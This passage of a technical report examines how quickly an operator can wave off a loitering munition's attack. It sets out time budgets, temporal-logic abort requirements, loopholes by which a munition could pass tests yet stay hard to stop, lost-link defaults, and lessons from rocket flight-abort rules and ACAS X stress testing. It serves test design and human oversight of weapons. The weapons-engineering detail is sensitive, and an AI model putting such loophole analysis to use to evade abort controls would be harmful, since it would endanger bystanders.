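The munition must therefore send its alert at least 11 seconds, or 330 metres, before the commit point. The truck is 75 metres beyond that point. The intervention deadline is two seconds before the commit point, which is nine seconds after the latest permitted alert.

Writing the requirement in metres would be risky. At its sprint speed of 185 kilometres per hour, the Switchblade 600 Block 2 would cover 330 metres in only 6.4 seconds.

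The budget also has no margin. If the uplink (the radio path from the operator to the munition) takes 4 seconds instead of 0.8, the whole sequence takes 14.2 seconds, which is 3.2 seconds longer than an 11-second window. The operator could make up the difference only by deciding in 2.8 seconds instead of 6.

Alternatively, the munition could send its alert 96 metres earlier, but the operator would start with a less detailed picture. AeroVironment notes in its patent that a small camera may not show enough detail from circling height to tell one vehicle or person from another. Operators can therefore start a dive just to get a closer look, intending to break it off. With an earlier alert, the operator may spend the extra seconds waiting for the truck to appear larger on the screen. Testers should measure how long operators take to judge the target at each alert distance, because it may not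 always be six seconds.

### Why average delays are the wrong input

Suppose the uplink takes 0.5 seconds in nine attacks out of ten and 3.5 seconds in the other. In the slow case, the munition starts to turn 2.7 seconds after its commit point, even though the average uplink time is the 0.8 seconds budgeted in the table.

Averages are misleading even without such outliers. If all six delays in the table are averages and the total is spread evenly above and below 11 seconds, about half of all attacks take longer than 11 seconds. An operator who needs the average time in every attack would be too late in about half of them.

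A better requirement gives each step a limit that it may exceed only in a stated share of attacks. If each of the six steps exceeds its limit in at most one attack in 100, at least 94 attacks in 100 stay within all six limits. Guaranteeing 99 in 100 this way requires each step to exceed its limit at most once in 600 attacks. The calculation is cautious because a quick decision can make up for a slow link.

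Jamming can delay the alert, blur the picture and hold up the abort order at once, so engineers could underestimate the total delay if they assume that the individual delays vary independently. Testers can avoid this assumption by timing the whole sequence in every run. They also need realistic operator response times, which have to come from experiments with people.

### Three requirements

Under the abort rule, every abort order sent before the intervention deadline must put the munition into a safe state within *T* seconds. "Safe" means that the munition is turning away and is not aiming at anything. According to the budget, *T* is 2 seconds, with 0.8 for the uplink and 1.2 for breaking off.

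`always (abort order sent and not later(0, 2) commit point passes → later(0, 2) safe state)`

The part after "and" limits the rule to orders sent early enough. If the munition passes its commit point within two seconds of an order, the order missed the deadline and the rule does not apply. The deadline has to be fixed in advance at two seconds before the commit point. If testers derived it from how quickly the munition responded, "every order sent before the deadline works" would be true by definition for any munition, however slow.

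The alert rule gives the operator time to intervene. Every commit point must follow an alert for the same attack, sent at least *W* and at most *V* seconds earlier. *W* is 11 seconds, taken from the time budget. *V* is 20 seconds here, so that an alert sent several minutes earlier does not count.

`always (commit point of attack k passes → earlier(11, 20) alert for attack k sent)`

*k* is the number the munition assigns to each attack. Because the rule depends on earlier events, the munition's computer can check it shortly before the commit point and turn the munition away if no valid alert exists.

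The no-release rule forbids any release from *d* seconds after a wave-off until the operator gives a new authorisation. Writing this rule requires a fourth temporal operator, *until*. "*a* until *b*" means that *a* holds up to the moment when *b* becomes true.

`always (wave-off sent → later(d, d) (no release until new authorisation))`

The expression *later(d, d)* means "exactly *d* seconds later". The rule needs the weaker of temporal logic's two versions of *until*, in which "no release" can continue to hold even if *b* never comes true. The stricter version requires *b* to come true at some point, so a munition that never receives a new authorisation would break the rule by flying harmlessly until the recording ends.

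For this munition, *d* is 4.5 seconds. The deadline falls two seconds before the commit point, which is 2.5 seconds before impact, and an order sent after the deadline cannot work. An authorisation that arrives during the 4.5 seconds does not count, and the operator has to repeat it.

Before testing a munition, engineers should check that it can satisfy all the rules at once. Chakraborty and colleagues ran such a check on the dressing robot's requirements and found a conflict. One called for the robot to confirm a command immediately when something was ambiguous or risky, while others called for it to use several means of communication before confirming.

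A customer could easily contradict the alert rule by demanding that the munition hit a target within ten seconds of detecting it, because the rule requires an alert at least 13.5 seconds before impact. If a missile launcher can leave cover, fire and hide again in ten seconds, this munition will not catch it, and a commander may decide that the abort window is not worth this limitation.

### How a munition can pass and still be hard to stop

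Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a well-formed formula is not necessarily a correct requirement. The three rules contain several loopholes that a manufacturer could use, deliberately or by accident.

The abort rule counts from the moment the operator sends the order, so the test includes the uplink delay. If it counted from the moment the munition receives the order, *T* would be 1.2 seconds, and a munition with a four-second uplink would pass even though its operator waits 5.2 seconds for a response. The rule also wouldn't apply to an order that never arrived. A munition's own log can only show when it received an order, so testers also need the log from the operator's console. They have to synchronise the two clocks, because any difference between them adds an error of the same size to every margin.

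The alert rule has the same problem. Its 11 seconds start when the munition sends the alert. Testers who count from when the alert appears on the screen must use 10.2 seconds instead. Counting from the screen is safer because an alert sent on time can still take five seconds to appear.

A munition could also pass the abort rule by declaring an early commit point. Suppose it dives for 20 seconds and reports at the start of the dive that it is committed. Every abort order during the dive then arrives "after the deadline", so the munition never has to turn away. Confusion over terms could have the same effect. AeroVironment uses "commit point" in its patent for the start of the dive, even though the aircraft can break off for most of the dive. An engineer who used that definition in the formula would exempt the munition from almost every wave-off.

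The alert rule gives some protection, since an earlier commit point requires an earlier alert. But a munition that circles for 40 minutes can easily send its alert before it starts to dive. Testers should therefore calculate the commit point from the munition's speed and turning ability. They can also order the munition to turn just after its declared commit point. If it still misses the truck, the declared point was too early.

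Sogokon and colleagues report a similar complaint about road rules that Mobileye researchers proposed for self-driving cars. Critics objected that the rules aimed to keep the car from causing accidents, and so from being blamed for them, when they should aim to avoid accidents altogether. Similarly, when the commit point is early, the operator always seems to be at fault for ordering the abort too late.

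A munition could also pass by sending "possible target" every second from launch to impact, so that there is always an alert between 11 and 20 seconds old. The operator learns nothing from these alerts and will probably stop looking. Numbering them doesn't help if every message carries the number of the next attack. One remedy is to count only the moment when an alert switches from off to on, and to allow one such moment per attack. The software in the dressing study detects this kind of switch for rules that begin with "upon". Testers would also have to limit false alarms, because a munition could switch on a new alert for every vehicle it passes.

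Stale video is harder to detect. The alert may arrive on time with the right number while the video beside it is six seconds old, so the operator judges the street as it was before the child climbed out of the truck. None of the three rules covers the video. A fourth could require the video to be less than a second old whenever an alert is on the screen.

Wave-offs in the last *d* seconds have no effect under the no-release rule. This is unavoidable for the final 4.5 seconds, but a manufacturer that sets *d* to 10 would also be excused when its munition ignores orders it could have carried out. The abort rule would catch some of these cases, but the two rules together still leave a gap. Suppose the operator waves off the munition ten seconds before impact. The munition is in a safe state two seconds later, as the abort rule requires, and explodes over a neighbouring house one second after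 that. It still passes the no-release rule, because three seconds is less than *d*.

The solution is to remove *d* and use the deadline instead:

`always (wave-off sent and not later(0, 2) commit point passes → later(2, 2) (no release until new authorisation))`

Every wave-off sent by the deadline now forbids a release from two seconds onwards. Failure to obey a wave-off is excused only if the order missed the deadline, and the manufacturer has no separate number to adjust.

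A new authorisation also has to name its target, because Switchblade operators can break off one attack and then attack the same target or another. Otherwise, an operator could wave off an attack on a truck and authorise one on a radar, and the munition could return to the truck without violating the requirement for a new authorisation. Giving each target its own number prevents this as long as the number stays with the right object. But if the tracking software switches from the truck to the bus behind it, the bus gets the truck's number, and the authorisation to attack the truck then applies to the bus.

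Testers can catch this in a simulation because they know which object is which, but in flight the munition's own software has to detect the slip. AeroVironment describes software that breaks off the dive when the camera image changes abruptly, which can mean that something is blocking the view of the target or that the software is tracking the wrong thing. A child beside a truck would change only a few pixels, so this kind of check can't replace an operator.

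An authorisation sent before a wave-off can also arrive after it and look new. Suppose the operator authorises an attack at second 0, then sees the child and sends a wave-off at second 1. A link fault delays the authorisation by six seconds, but the wave-off gets through in 0.8 seconds. The munition breaks off, then receives what looks like permission to attack again. It would accept this even under the original 4.5-second no-release rule, because the message arrives at second 6, half a second after the ban on early authorisations ends. To prevent this, each authorisation should carry the time the operator sent it, and the munition should ignore any sent before the latest wave-off.

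### What the munition does when the link fails

When the operator's messages stop arriving, the munition must either continue the attack or break it off. AeroVironment describes both options in its patent. The aircraft can complete the dive and deliver its payload without further input, or it can climb until it regains contact and then transmit the images it stored in the meantime. According to the patent, the link is likely to fail late in an attack, because hills and trees can come between the aircraft and the operator as the aircraft nears the ground. The operator may therefore lose contact just when a wave-off would matter most.

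If the munition continues its attack by default when the link fails, the operator cannot protect a child who appears afterwards. Breaking off by default lets an enemy stop every attack by jamming the radio, and a launcher that the operator correctly identified may then fire at a town. It also leaves an armed aircraft in the air with a limited battery. The Switchblade 300 can be destroyed in flight if it finds no target before its battery runs out, according to *AeroVironment Switchblade*. A munition that has lost its link would have to destroy itself without an order, preferably away from places such as schools.

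Testers can only check the default if someone has written it down, and Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for lost links. A rule for breaking off could require that the munition has recently received a message:

`always (commit point passes → earlier(0, 3) message from the operator received)`

The operator's console would send such messages automatically, perhaps twice a second, as long as the link works. With a limit of three seconds, the attack would still go ahead if the link failed 2.9 seconds before the commit point. A limit of one second would shorten this gap, but then even a brief interruption just before the commit point would end the attack. If one dive in five had such an interruption, the munition would abandon a fifth of its attacks unnecessarily, and commanders would be tempted to switch the rule off.

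The rule also checks only the link from the console to the munition. The console's automatic messages may reach the munition while the operator is looking at a frozen picture. To check the other direction too, each message would have to confirm that the console has just received a new image.

The best default probably depends on the mission. Continuing an attack on a warship in open sea puts few bystanders at risk. In a town, breaking off is easier to justify, even though the enemy can exploit it. The commander could choose the setting before launch, as long as testers have tried both and the operator can see which one is active.

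If a munition continues by default, link failures also limit how reliable its abort window can be. If the link fails early enough to block a wave-off in one dive out of 20, the operator can stop at most 95 percent of attacks, however quickly the rest of the system works.

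## How rocket launch ranges set a deadline for flight abort

A rocket that veers off course can come down on a town. Launch ranges, the sites that host launches and protect the public from them, therefore require many rockets to carry equipment for flight abort, which means ending the flight early. This often involves breaking open the propellant tanks or shutting down the engines, so that the wreckage falls into the sea or onto cleared land. An abort that comes a few seconds late may drop the wreckage on people, so before launch, planners calculate the latest time at which an abort would still protect them. US rules have required that calculation for about 20 years, and it includes the time a person takes to decide.

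The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of its regulations, and its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) explains how to comply. Flight abort is generally mandatory if a foreseeable failure would cause, on average, more than one casualty per 1,000 occurrences among people outside the areas the launch operator controls. If the average exceeds one casualty per 100 occurrences, the abort system must be highly reliable. The usual standard for that reliability is RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which the US military test ranges share. Sweden's Esrange also applies it, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

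### A line on the map

Most abort rules depend on the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped now. This point moves ahead of the rocket. Before launch, planners draw lines on a map that the point must not cross, and crossing one triggers the abort. Other limits apply to altitude, direction of flight or the rocket's condition. For example, if vibration is about to exceed what the abort equipment can withstand, the flight has to end while an abort is still possible.

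Launch operators have to state these limits as numbers before the flight. The FAA rejects rules that rely on knowledge of the future, such as "abort if the rocket will endanger this town". It also warns against relying on "obviously erratic" flight, because people may disagree about when a flight fits that description. Safety officers usually have such a rule for failures nobody foresaw, but planners cannot count on it in a safety analysis of foreseeable failures. They have to use measurable signs instead, such as how fast the rocket is turning.

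### How delays move the line

The rocket keeps flying while people and equipment respond to a crossing. The FAA measures this delay from the actual crossing, which happens before anyone sees it on a screen, until the abort has taken effect and either the impact point has stopped moving or the net thrust is zero. In this invented example, the impact point moves towards a coast at 500 metres per second.

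| Step | Time (s) | Movement of the impact point (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking equipment detects the rocket's new position | 0.4 | 200 |
| Computers process the data and update the display | 0.35 | 175 |
| The safety officer decides and sends the abort command | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| The command reaches the rocket | 0.1 | 50 |
| The rocket's thrust ends | 0.15 | 75 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1,500 |

The line therefore has to be 1.5 kilometres in front of the last acceptable impact point, which already allows for the spread of the debris. The FAA recommends keeping the danger area at least ten miles from the shore to protect boats. The time budget is much like the munition's, with the line in place of the alert. The commit point comes when the impact point reaches the last acceptable place. According to the Range Commanders Council, most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between command and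 termination, so the officer's intervention deadline is a quarter of a second before the commit point.

The same calculation can give the deadline as a time after liftoff. In an FAA example, a rocket on its planned path can break up as late as 230 seconds after liftoff without endangering people in South America. If the total delay is two seconds, the check on whether the rocket may continue has to take place at 228 seconds.

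The safety officer usually accounts for the largest and least certain part of the delay. The FAA wants launch operators to measure this part by showing officers simulated failures of different kinds, with noisy data. The operators time each officer from when the display shows the violation until the officer starts the abort. Officers tend to take longer if the rocket looked healthy beforehand, or if they have to confirm the violation with several tracking sources. Some ranges train officers to act before the rocket crosses the line, so their delay can be negative.

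As with the munition, planners can't draw the line from the average delay alone. Part 417, a set of launch rules the FAA issued in 2006, required analysts to establish both the mean delay and how the delays were distributed, including the variation in human response time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). For its strictest check, the FAA now adds three standard deviations to the delay. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.5 seconds, mostly because of the officer, planners have to allow for 4.5 seconds and move the line to 2.25 kilometres from the last acceptable point.

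### When there is no room for a line

Moving the line further from the coast brings it closer to rockets that are flying properly. Planners also don't want to destroy a rocket that strays briefly but could recover. The FAA's method is to simulate the sharpest turn the rocket could physically make, typically for at least five seconds, and put the line beyond the points the rocket reaches.

Suppose the edge of the normal flight corridor is 4.5 kilometres from the last acceptable impact point. Five seconds of the sharpest turn move the impact point 2.5 kilometres towards the coast, and the slow officer needs another 2.25 kilometres. The total is 4.75 kilometres, so no position for the line meets both requirements. An automatic system with a total delay of one second and a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, which the FAA considers typical, would need only 650 metres instead of the officer's 2.25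 kilometres, leaving ample room for the line.

Planners who have no room can combine several kinds of limit or compare the risks of different positions, and they may also have to change the mission. The Range Commanders Council warns that extra delay can restrict the permitted trajectories, leave fewer days with acceptable wind and force the destruction of a rocket that might still have been useful.

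An abort can also do more harm than letting the rocket continue, and Part 450 prohibits limits that would have this effect. On some launches from Florida, the permitted paths pass over Bermuda. Planners surround the island with a boundary at which a faulty rocket must abort. Once a rocket is inside, letting it fly on is usually safest, because debris from an abort could hit the island. The rules forbid an abort there, even though the equipment could still carry one out.

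### When the tracking data stops

If tracking fails, people on the ground may not know whether the rocket has crossed a safety boundary. It may be turning towards a city, or it may be flying perfectly with a broken sensor, in which case an abort would only scatter debris over ships and aircraft. The FAA's solution is a countdown that starts when all tracking data is lost, and the flight is aborted if the countdown reaches zero.

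The length of the countdown depends on how quickly the rocket could become dangerous. Analysts simulate the sharpest turns from within normal flight, discard those that would tear the rocket apart before it reached a limit, and find the shortest time to the limit among the rest. If the line in the example is 3.3 kilometres from the corridor, the impact point could reach it in 6.6 seconds, which is rounded down to a six-second countdown. The planners then compare the countdown with the length of ordinary data interruptions, such as a GPS receiver losing its signal. If the data might take eight seconds to return on a healthy flight, they have to refine the analysis, move the limits or change the mission.

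A rocket already off its normal path gets less time, typically a second or less. If it can no longer complete any useful mission, the flight must end at once unless the debris would fall on a populated area.

Losing the command link is a separate problem, because the safety officer may still see the rocket but be unable to stop it. The Range Commanders Council allows a fail-safe for this, in which the receiver on the rocket ends the flight if a regular signal is missing for longer than a preset time. The launch company has to accept that a radio fault may then destroy a healthy rocket. Ranges can accept this risk more easily than armies can, since nobody is normally trying to jam a commercial launch.

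The munition's message rule in the previous section works similarly, but its three-second limit was a choice. A launch range can calculate its limit because physics restricts how fast a rocket can turn. To calculate one for the munition, testers would need to know how quickly the scene around a target can change. It can change in a couple of seconds, for example if a child climbs out of a truck.

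### Taking the safety officer out of the final decision

An autonomous flight safety system decides on board the rocket whether to abort. Its computers compare the rocket's position and speed with limits loaded before launch, and end the flight if the rocket breaks one. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no interruption longer than three seconds.

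Defense Daily's *Air Force Eyes Autonomous Flight Safety For All Space Launches* reported that the US Air Force planned to adopt such systems for all its launches within five years to make operations more efficient. SpaceX was already using one. The Space Force has since required space launch users of the Eastern and Western Ranges to switch by October 1, 2025, according to *Flight Termination System*, a guide from Space Launch Delta 30, the unit that runs the launch range at Vandenberg in California. The stated reasons are resilience, lower costs and the capacity for more launches. They do not include faster aborts, although removing the officer's two seconds from the example would shorten the delay more than any improvement to the equipment.

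People still make most of the decisions, but earlier. Planners choose the limits, and range staff check the data loaded for each mission. Although the switch to autonomous systems is under way, the Range Commanders Council still requires approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system may replace the command link. The autonomous system can also run alongside the link.

An officer can use the "obviously erratic" rule to stop a rocket that does something nobody predicted, but a computer can stop it only if the behaviour violates one of its limits, such as a maximum rate of turn. Autonomous abort therefore best suits launches whose dangerous failures engineers can list in advance.

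### How ranges test an abort

Engineers start by breaking the sequence into steps and measuring each delay to within a tenth of a second. They test the abort rules repeatedly as they develop the system. RCC 319 requires an autonomous system to be able to take part in a full test while installed exactly as it will fly. Testers can cover its GPS antennas with caps that transmit a simulated flight, then check whether it orders an abort at the right moment. They also inject faults to check that the fail-safe circuits respond.

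The software must handle failures of the computer it runs on, including a single flipped bit in memory, a jump to the wrong part of the program and a flood of random data. Independent reviewers check the software before a range approves it, and again after any change. Space Launch Delta 30 has test cases for validating the data loaded for each mission.

Analysts use simulated failures for the same purpose as falsification elsewhere, but their search is simpler because they know that the worst case for the line is usually the sharpest turn that leaves the rocket intact. They can simulate that turn from many starting times, a second or less apart near populated areas. Where a debris map does not show whether aborting is safer, they run each failure twice, once with a working abort and once without. If the abort makes things worse, they have to change the limits. A weapons tester could use the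 same comparison to find out where a munition ends up after a wave-off.

RCC 319 also sets a reliability target of 99.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for the termination system. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 aborts in a row without a failure. No range destroys that many rockets, so the Range Commanders Council accepts evidence from backup components, tests of individual parts under harsh conditions and checks of the whole system before flight. The target does not cover the officer's decision, so a system that meets it may still end a flight too late if the officer delays the command.

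### What weapons testers could borrow

Part 450 sets no standard reaction time for safety officers. Each launch operator has to measure its own delays and show that its limits allow for them. A slower officer leaves the rocket less room to fly, which gives the operator a reason to improve the training or the display. A munition's maker could face the same rule, and longer delays would then reduce the number of targets the munition could attack.

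Launch ranges also keep control of flight termination away from the company that wants the flight to continue. Under RCC 319, range safety staff control the termination system, and the company may not activate it without their approval. The system must keep working when the rocket's other systems fail. A typical munition's wave-off depends on the operator who approved the attack, and may use the same radio and computer as the attack itself. A separate supervisor with a separate link would be more independent, but could add several seconds if they had to study the picture first.

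The abort criterion is much harder to transfer to weapons. A safety officer has to notice that the rocket has crossed the line and confirm that the crossing is real, but does not need to know who lives on the coast, whereas the operator watching the truck has to judge whether the people in it are civilians. No line drawn before the attack can settle that. "Abort if the target is obviously civilian" has the same weakness as "abort if the rocket is obviously erratic", but it may be the most important rule for a weapon.

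Some checks on an attack are geometric, such as the distance to a known hospital. If the munition made these checks itself, as it can for its time and area limits, the operator would have more time to look at the target. This would resemble autonomous flight abort more than letting the munition choose its targets would, because a flight safety system can only end a flight.

Mistaken aborts also have different consequences for rockets and munitions. Terminating a rocket's flight on a false alarm destroys the vehicle and its payload. A munition can often attack again after a wave-off, so its operator can stop an attack on weaker evidence than a safety officer would need, unless the target will soon fire or escape.

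## Stress-testing an aircraft collision avoidance system with delayed pilots

Launch ranges measure how quickly their safety officers respond and place the abort line accordingly. An airliner's collision avoidance system also depends on a person responding within seconds, but nobody can time every pilot who will use it, so its designers base the timing of warnings on an assumed pilot response. In 2015 and 2018, researchers published automated searches for failures in ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system. The searches still found near collisions when simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay.

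### Advisories and the five-second pilot

Large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and works independently of air traffic control. The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA created ACAS X to replace it, partly because TCAS would produce many more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) includes ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, among the systems permitted in US airspace. According to FlightGlobal, EU law has accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS since March 2025.

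Both systems issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory draws the pilots' attention to another aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", and typically comes 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The system can later strengthen or reverse the instruction. If both aircraft have the equipment, their systems exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft in the same direction. Pilots must carry out the instruction themselves, so it has no effect if they do not respond.

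*A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) describes the standard pilot model that engineers use in simulations. The simulated pilot responds to an initial advisory after 5 seconds, accelerating up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity, and to later advisories after 2.5 seconds, with somewhat stronger acceleration. TCAS times its advisories to allow for the 5-second response.

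At those values, an aircraft in level flight has gained 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after a climb advisory, and nearly half of that time is the pilot's delay. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, gaining the same height takes 15.6 seconds. That may still be soon enough if the advisory was right from the start, but if the system has to reverse it, the delay occurs twice, once for each advisory.

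### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure. Probability matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. Another aircraft can always swerve at the last moment, and a search for the lowest margin may return that case, which gives designers little to work on. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues first tried the method on a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues gave the full account in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

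The method treats a simulation as a sequential decision problem, in which a program makes one choice at each step and receives a score for the whole series. Here the program plays the surroundings and tries to make the system fail. At every step it chooses the disturbances, the system under test reacts, and the simulation moves on. A separate model gives the probability *p* of each disturbance. The goal is to

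`maximise p(step 1) × p(step 2) × … × p(last step), provided the run ends in a failure`

The score, or reward, has three parts:

- For each step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.
- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a large fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, the program loses points in proportion to how far the run was from failing. This guides the search before it has found its first failure.

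Suppose the invented munition from the section on wave-offs now sends its alert 13 seconds before the commit point instead of 11, which gives it a margin of two seconds. The operator's screen and the uplink are each 1.2 seconds late in one attack out of 20. In one attack out of 1,000, the uplink fails for three seconds before delivering the order. The bonus for a failure is 100 points.

| Screen | Uplink | Margin (s) | How often | Reward |
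|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | +2.0 | 9 in 10 | −2.1 |
| Late | Normal | +0.8 | 1 in 21 | −3.8 |
| Normal | Late | +0.8 | 1 in 21 | −3.8 |
| Late | Late | −0.4 | 1 in 400 | 94.0 |
| Normal | Fails | −1.0 | 1 in 1,050 | 93.0 |
| Late | Fails | −2.2 | 1 in 20,000 | 90.1 |

A search for the lowest margin would return the last row, a failure that occurs once in 20,000 attacks. Adaptive stress testing returns the row in which both are late, which accounts for five of every seven failures. The bonus must also be large enough, because without one the undisturbed run would score −2.1 and the most likely failure −6.0, and the search would return a run in which nothing goes wrong.

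A simulated aircraft encounter lasted up to 50 steps, with a practically unlimited choice of disturbances at each one, so the possibilities could not all be checked by hand as six rows can. The FAA had also supplied the prototype as a finished program that hid its internal state, so Lee and colleagues could not save a simulation halfway and return to it later. Instead, they had the search choose seeds rather than disturbances. A seed is a number that determines what a random number generator produces, so the same seeds always lead to the same run. To get back to step 20 of an earlier run, the search restarts the simulation and enters the same 20 seeds.

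These seeds form a tree, with a new level of branches at each step. In every run, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

`average score + c × √(ln N / n)`

where *N* is the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, and *c* determines how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point, it finishes the run with random seeds and adds the final score to the average of every branch it followed. The supply of seeds is so large that the search could try a new one every time and never find out which were promising, so a second formula limits how fast it adds branches. With the settings for ACAS X, it would have tried about 25 seeds at a point it had visited 100 times. This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search. Other reinforcement learning methods, which improve their choices by trial and error, can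 take its place.

### Near collisions with pilots who obeyed

Lee and colleagues started each search from a realistic position that was likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search could vary how pilots flew before they responded to an advisory and how they turned afterwards. Lee and colleagues assumed that the sensors were perfect and that pilots obeyed every advisory, after five seconds for the initial one and three for later ones. The standard delay for later advisories is 2.5 seconds, which was probably rounded up because the simulation advanced in one-second steps.

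| Search | Starting positions | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | In 18 of them |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | In 25 of them |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 runs, from 10 positions |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 runs, from 22 positions |

Lee and colleagues also ran random sampling on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time as the tree search. Random sampling found no near collisions, while the tree search found more the longer it ran.

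The 18 percent came from a search for near collisions in encounters that started from dangerous positions, so it is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe. In other simulations of millions of encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 percent compared with TCAS.

The pilots' delay contributed to many of the failures. In one, the system told a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below the other aircraft and led towards it. The system reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay in responding left too little time for the reversal to work. In a run with TCAS, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times as the pilots followed instructions that had been right a few seconds earlier. ACAS X avoided the collision from the same starting position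 by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and keeping to them.

A delayed response can therefore do more harm than using up time, because the right response may have changed by the time the pilot acts. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, a 2019 paper on a neural network that issues similar advisories, shows this by calculation. When pilots could respond up to three seconds late, safety was no longer guaranteed. A pilot told to descend might climb at first, end up above the other aircraft, and begin descending only after receiving a new instruction to keep climbing.

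Pilot delay did not cause every failure. With three aircraft, the systems still coordinate in pairs, and in some runs each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three pilots then received the same instruction, so following it gave them no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The searches also showed a drawback of one of the main improvements in ACAS X, its later alerts. Alerting later than TCAS avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A munition's designers face the same choice when they decide how early to alert the operator. Lee and colleagues judged nearly all the failures they found to be very rare in practice, and a designer could reasonably accept some of them in return for fewer unnecessary alerts.

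### The method since then

Researchers still use adaptive stress testing largely in its original form. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, again with a program that chooses disturbances and a reward that favours likely failures. The method is also taught now. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues cover testing safety-critical systems in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026. A 2025 JuliaCon talk demonstrated some of the book's algorithms on two aircraft trying to avoid a collision.

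Much of the newer work looks for many different failures instead of the single most likely one, because a team that repairs that one still needs to know what the next one is. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, the type often used to generate images, to produce disturbances that lead to failures. The model scored 0.89 on how well its failures matched the true distribution of failures, against 0.64 for an established sampling method. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a generator towards cases with a high score for closeness to failure makes failures more frequent only if failures tend to score higher than harmless runs. A poorly chosen measure of closeness can therefore lead the search away from failures.

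Failures in a simulator often do not occur in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a few results from the real system to correct the simulator's predictions, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real tests. On driving and robotics tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. It could suit munitions, since live trials are expensive.

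### Abort failures a search can find

A search on a munition's abort system would vary the link, the screen, the scene and the timing of events to find runs that break the three wave-off requirements. The cases below are invented, but several resemble failures in the aircraft tests.

Delays that add up are the simplest case, as in the table above. Their probabilities need care because Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent. Suppose jamming blocks the link in one second out of 100. If the seconds were independent, the probability of three blocked seconds in a row would be one in a million. But if jamming continues into the next second nine times out of ten, the probability is about one in 120. A search that wrongly assumed independence would treat a three-second outage as far less likely than failures that are actually much rarer. Testers can prevent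 this by including whether the link is jammed in the simulated state, so that the chance of another blocked second depends on it.

Lost messages can be dangerous even when the munition carries out the order. Suppose the operator sends a wave-off and the munition turns away, but its confirmation gets lost. Seeing no response, the operator presses the key again. If the same key also cancels a wave-off, the second press resumes the attack. A test that drops only orders, and never confirmations, would miss this. Messages that arrive out of sequence can have a similar effect, for example when an old authorisation reaches the munition after a wave-off.

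One operator may also have to handle alerts from several weapons. In the time budget, the operator needs 8.2 seconds to notice an alert, decide and send the order. If a second munition sends its alert three seconds after the first, the operator gets to it 5.2 seconds late, and the munition would begin to turn away 3.2 seconds after its commit point. With these figures, alerts have to be at least 6.2 seconds apart to avoid this.

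That case violates none of the three requirements. Both munitions sent their alerts early enough, and the abort rule does not apply to the order that missed its deadline. A search would report no failure unless testers added a requirement for the whole sequence, for example that every attack on a civilian vehicle in the simulation must end in a successful wave-off.

A change of mode can cancel a wave-off. Suppose the operator waves off an attack and the link fails half a second later. The munition switches to its lost-link mode, which the commander has set to "continue the attack", so the software resumes the attack it has just broken off. The wave-off and the lost-link mode both work when tested separately, so testers will see the failure only if the link fails soon after the wave-off. A search can find the interval that causes it by varying the time of the link failure.

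Under the rule for lost links, the munition may pass its commit point only if it has received a message from the operator's console in the last three seconds. Suppose a programmer also restarts the timer for this rule whenever the munition starts tracking a new target. If two similar trucks drive side by side and the tracking software jumps from one to the other every two seconds, the timer never reaches three seconds, and the munition can pass its commit point even though the link failed long ago. To find this error, the search must be able to place vehicles in the scene as well as disturb the radio.

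Lee and colleagues' method of comparing two systems would be useful after a software update. A tester could run the old and new versions side by side and search for attacks that the old version breaks off in time but the new one doesn't. This would focus the search on what the update made worse, which testers are also supposed to look for under Directive 3000.09 when software changes.

### How slow may the simulated operator be?

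All of these searches need an operator model. If the search can set the operator's delay to any value, it can break any requirement for a successful wave-off. A munition that gives the operator 40 minutes fails when the operator takes 41, but that failure is not evidence of a fault in the munition. If the delay is fixed, the search cannot find failures caused by a slower response. The ACAS X tests could not have found a near collision caused by a pilot who took nine seconds to respond, or by one who ignored the advisory. Lee and colleagues mention random response times as a possible extension.

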